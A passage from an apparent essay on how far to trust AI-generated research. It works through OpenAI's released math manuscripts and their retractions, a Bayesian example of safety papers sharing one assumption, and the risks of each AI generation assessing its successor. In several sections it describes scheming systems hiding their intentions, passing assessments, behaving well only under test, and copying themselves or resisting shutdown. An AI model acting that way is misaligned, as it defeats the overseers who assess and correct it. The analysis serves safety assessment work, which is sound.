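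Bastounis and colleagues don't claim that the written proof is wrong. According to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI's approach to mathematics does not add up*, Hansen thinks the Lean code contains a solution, and OpenAI says its models may have found two distinct proofs. Mathematicians can therefore be fairly confident in the theorem, but anyone who wants to reuse a step from the paper has to check it themselves.

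*Unit* (2026), which describes a new program for checking formal proofs, suggests writing these proofs so that each step in the text has a named counterpart in the code. This would help people compare the text with the code, but it could not prove that they match. Bastounis and colleagues argue that, in general, no computation can guarantee a faithful translation of mathematical text.

### 722 manuscripts in one day

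On 6 October 2026, OpenAI released 722 mathematical manuscripts, most of them produced by an unreleased model. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* reports that the manuscripts form 372 groups of related results and came from an evaluation on roughly 4,000 problems. About 42% of the main results had a Lean proof, according to Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026), and OpenAI described the collection as raw research data.

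Someone has to read the arguments for the remaining results, which has been difficult. Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026) describes a senior mathematician who found the paper on one of his favourite problems unintelligible.

OpenAI withdrew three of its 722 manuscripts within a day of releasing them because of a single sign error, which invalidated an argument in one and a construction that the other two depended on (Retraction Watch, *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts*, 2026). OpenAI also revised another 14 to fix problems with proofs, statements, hypotheses and citations, according to Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems*. Those 17 manuscripts are 2.4% of the collection, but this is weak evidence of the true error rate because most of the others have probably had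 few careful readers. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, expects most of the results to be correct or fixable and some of the proofs to contain errors, possibly serious ones.

Sutherland also wants OpenAI to publish the thousands of problems that its model failed to solve. This would help people decide how far to trust a manuscript that nobody has checked. If the model presented a wrong proof as correct for just 1% of the 4,000 problems, and nobody filtered these cases out, about 40 of the 372 groups would be wrong, or more than a tenth. A reader who saw only the published manuscripts could not estimate this error rate.

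In another case, outsiders can't read the argument. On 26 October OpenAI announced that its model had proved part of the Yang–Mills problem, which concerns the mathematical foundations of particle physics. Hindustan Times reports that the company has kept the 1,147-page proof private while a committee of five physicists decides what to do with it. The committee says it would like to be convinced the proof is correct before releasing it. For now, nobody else can tell whether the chain of trust ends with someone who has adequate evidence.

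### Why safety is harder to certify than a theorem

There is no agreed way to write "this system is safe" as a formal statement, and writing one would be most of the problem in alignment. If developers had such a statement, agents could supply a proof of any length and people would only have the small job of reading the statement, as in mathematics. Developers might manage to prove that a system never outputs a particular string of text, but most harmful actions have no such fixed form. The same command might repair one server and sabotage another. The statement would have to describe the circumstances that make an action harmful and everything the developers care about protecting.

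An overall safety assessment therefore gives a probability that a system is dangerous, and Bowkis and colleagues want that probability to be calibrated. If developers gave each of many systems a 1% chance of being dangerous, about one in a hundred should turn out to be dangerous. Weather forecasters can check their calibration every day, but developers would need many powerful systems whose true motives they had somehow established.

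Most fields can survive poor judgement because later work corrects it. Bowkis and colleagues note that this happens fairly reliably in physics, where hypotheses are easy to test, and less reliably in psychology. In alignment, the correction might come only after a deployed system has done serious harm. Developers currently get smaller warnings. Bowkis and colleagues accept that misalignment in current models is often easy to catch, because their intentions often show in their reasoning. While such warnings keep coming, people can rely on results they don't understand, much as doctors did with aspirin. But a system that hides its intentions might give developers no early warning.

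### Ten papers with one assumption

A company without a formal proof might try to collect a lot of evidence instead. Ten independent experts who agree are more convincing than one, but ten copies of an AI agent are not independent. They share the same weights (the numbers learned in training), data and training process. If they learned from the same flawed reward model, they also share its biases.

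Human reviewers share biases, and research papers share methods and assumptions no matter who writes them. Bowkis and colleagues expect agents to make this overlap worse, though they don't measure by how much.

Bowkis and colleagues imagine ten papers that each give evidence that the next system isn't scheming. All ten might assume the "persona selection model", the theory that training selects one of the characters a language model has learned to imitate. Their example has no numbers, but invented ones can illustrate how much a shared assumption could matter. Suppose the system is equally likely to be safe or dangerous before anyone reads the papers, and each favourable result is twice as likely if the system is safe as if it is dangerous.

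1. **Treat the papers as independent.** Each one doubles the odds that the system is safe. After ten, the odds are 2¹⁰ = 1,024 to 1, so the chance of danger is 1/(1 + 1,024), or about 0.1%.
2. **Add a shared assumption.** All ten papers rely on an assumption that has a 10% chance of being false. If it is false, the tests can't tell the two kinds of system apart, and a dangerous system gets ten favourable results as often as a safe one.
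3. **Compare the two kinds of system.** Relative to a safe system, a dangerous one gets ten favourable results with probability 0.9 × 1/1,024 + 0.1 × 1, or about 0.101.
4. **Work out the chance of danger.** It is 0.101/(1 + 0.101), or about 9%.

(This takes for granted that a safe system gets the same results whether or not the assumption holds, and that the assumption is no more likely to be false for a dangerous system than for a safe one.)

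The danger is more than 90 times as great as the first step suggested, even though every paper may have reported its results correctly. More papers of the same kind hardly help:

| Favourable papers | Chance of danger if independent | Chance of danger with the shared assumption |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 33% | 35% |
| 5 | 3% | 11% |
| 10 | 0.1% | 9% |
| 20 | 0.0001% | 9% |

An eleventh paper that relied on the same assumption would lower the chance of danger from 9.2% to 9.1%. An equally informative paper that didn't need the assumption would lower it to 4.8%. Studying the assumption directly would be better still. If that work reduced the chance that the assumption is false from 10% to 1%, the chance of danger would fall to about 1.1%. A team with limited reading time should therefore spend some of it looking for assumptions the papers share.

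The ten results should also make a careful reader more suspicious of the assumption. On these numbers, the chance that it is false rises from 10% to 18%, because ten good results in a row are more likely when every system passes the tests.

This example is easy because it gives the assumption and a probability. In practice, the researchers may not have noticed what their papers share, and comparing the papers two at a time may not reveal it. Suppose someone flips two fair coins and writes down whether they match. Knowing one of these three facts doesn't help you guess either of the others, but knowing any two gives you the third. Groups of papers can depend on each other in the same way. The connections can also change suddenly. If a new system learned to manipulate its own training, every paper that relied on this being impossible would fail at once.

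Ten human papers that shared an assumption would give the same 9%. But human researchers at rival institutions often have something to gain from attacking each other's assumptions. A developer could try to recreate this by using agents from several companies, which seems worth doing. However, those agents will have learned from much of the same text, and Kirgis and colleagues found that models from two companies failed in similar ways.

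Bowkis and colleagues suggest borrowing from safety engineering, where people diagram which pieces of evidence depend on others. They don't think existing forms of scalable oversight can assess this kind of evidence. Debate, for example, breaks a claim into steps linked by deduction, while the evidence about a system consists of probabilities that depend on one another.

### When each generation vouches for the next

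Under the plan to automate alignment research, each agent helps people assess its successor. If five assessments in a row each left a 9% chance that the system was dangerous, and these chances were independent, the chance that at least one of the five systems was dangerous would be about 38% (1 − 0.91⁵). A company that had treated its papers as independent would estimate that chance at about 0.5%.

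The risks would not be independent. Once a scheming system had passed its assessment, it would help assess the next one, and nobody could rely on the numbers after that. An honest system could also pass on its mistakes, such as a flawed measure that later generations adopt.

The plan's supporters hope to keep each step small enough that the current agent can do the research needed to align the next one. This makes each link in the chain more plausible. But the chain still has to end with someone who has the evidence, and as it gets longer, more of that evidence consists of research by earlier agents.

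Bowkis and colleagues add a requirement that addresses part of this problem. If the next agent will also do alignment research, the assessment has to estimate whether people could judge that research well enough to assess the generation of agents after it. A safe agent could still fail this requirement if nobody could follow its work. A company that followed the requirement would sometimes have to stop at a system it had no other reason to distrust.

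People can most easily stop relying on a result early on, while humans still choose the measures. If they find a flaw in a measure then, they can rerun the affected experiments and keep using the previous system in the meantime. They also need to know what else depends on the flawed result. OpenAI could withdraw the two dependent manuscripts along with the faulty one because their connection to it was known. An alignment team would need a similar record linking each result to the assessments that cite it, and each assessment to the systems approved on the basis of it.

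Withdrawing a system becomes harder once customers and researchers depend on it, and harder still if the people who could do the work without it have lost the skill. It may be impossible if a dangerous system can copy itself elsewhere or prevent people from switching it off. A cautious team would therefore keep the last generation of the system whose research people could still judge, along with enough staff who know how to work with it. If experts disagreed about an assessment, the team could follow Hardwig's advice to suspend judgement, which here would mean not deploying the system, but competitors might not wait.

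### One predictor for everyone

A predictor might handle the ten papers better than an agent would. It averages over many theories and doesn't treat the papers' claims as facts, so it could include the possibility that the shared assumption is false and give 9% instead of 0.1%. A researcher could ask which assumption would change the answer most if it were false, and then test that one.

This would be an advantage, but nobody has yet shown that a predictor can do it. Researchers could test this on sets of related events with known outcomes, as Bowkis and colleagues propose for agents. Good results would be encouraging, but researchers would still have to judge whether the skill carried over to questions about a new AI system.

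Everyone may also come to depend on the same predictor. Suppose that Scientist AI, which is meant to check agents as well as advise researchers, underestimates how often models behave well only because they recognise a test. That one mistake would defeat three checks, because Scientist AI might overrate a new training technique, reassure a researcher who asks for a second opinion, and approve the actions of an agent trained with that technique.

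Different teams could train several predictors on different data. Comparing the predictors should reveal errors that arose by chance in one training run, but not errors caused by gaps in the evidence, because every predictor would have the same gaps. Where the evidence has gaps, the predictors' answers should at least be uncertain, and people would have to take that uncertainty seriously even if they had hoped for permission to go ahead.

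The predictor plan has a shorter chain of trust in one respect. The main argument for a predictor's safety concerns how developers train it, and people can examine that argument without relying on an earlier predictor. Developers would lose this advantage if they used one predictor to approve its successor. They would lose some of it if agents wrote most of the research the predictor learned from, because its answers would then depend on the agents' work.

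Users can also trace an answer back to measurements, as the researcher in the earlier example did by looking up the test records. She then had some of the evidence herself, as Hardwig's condition requires. But if a hundred teams use the same predictor and each assumes that another team has looked at the records, they all rely on the predictor's own estimate.
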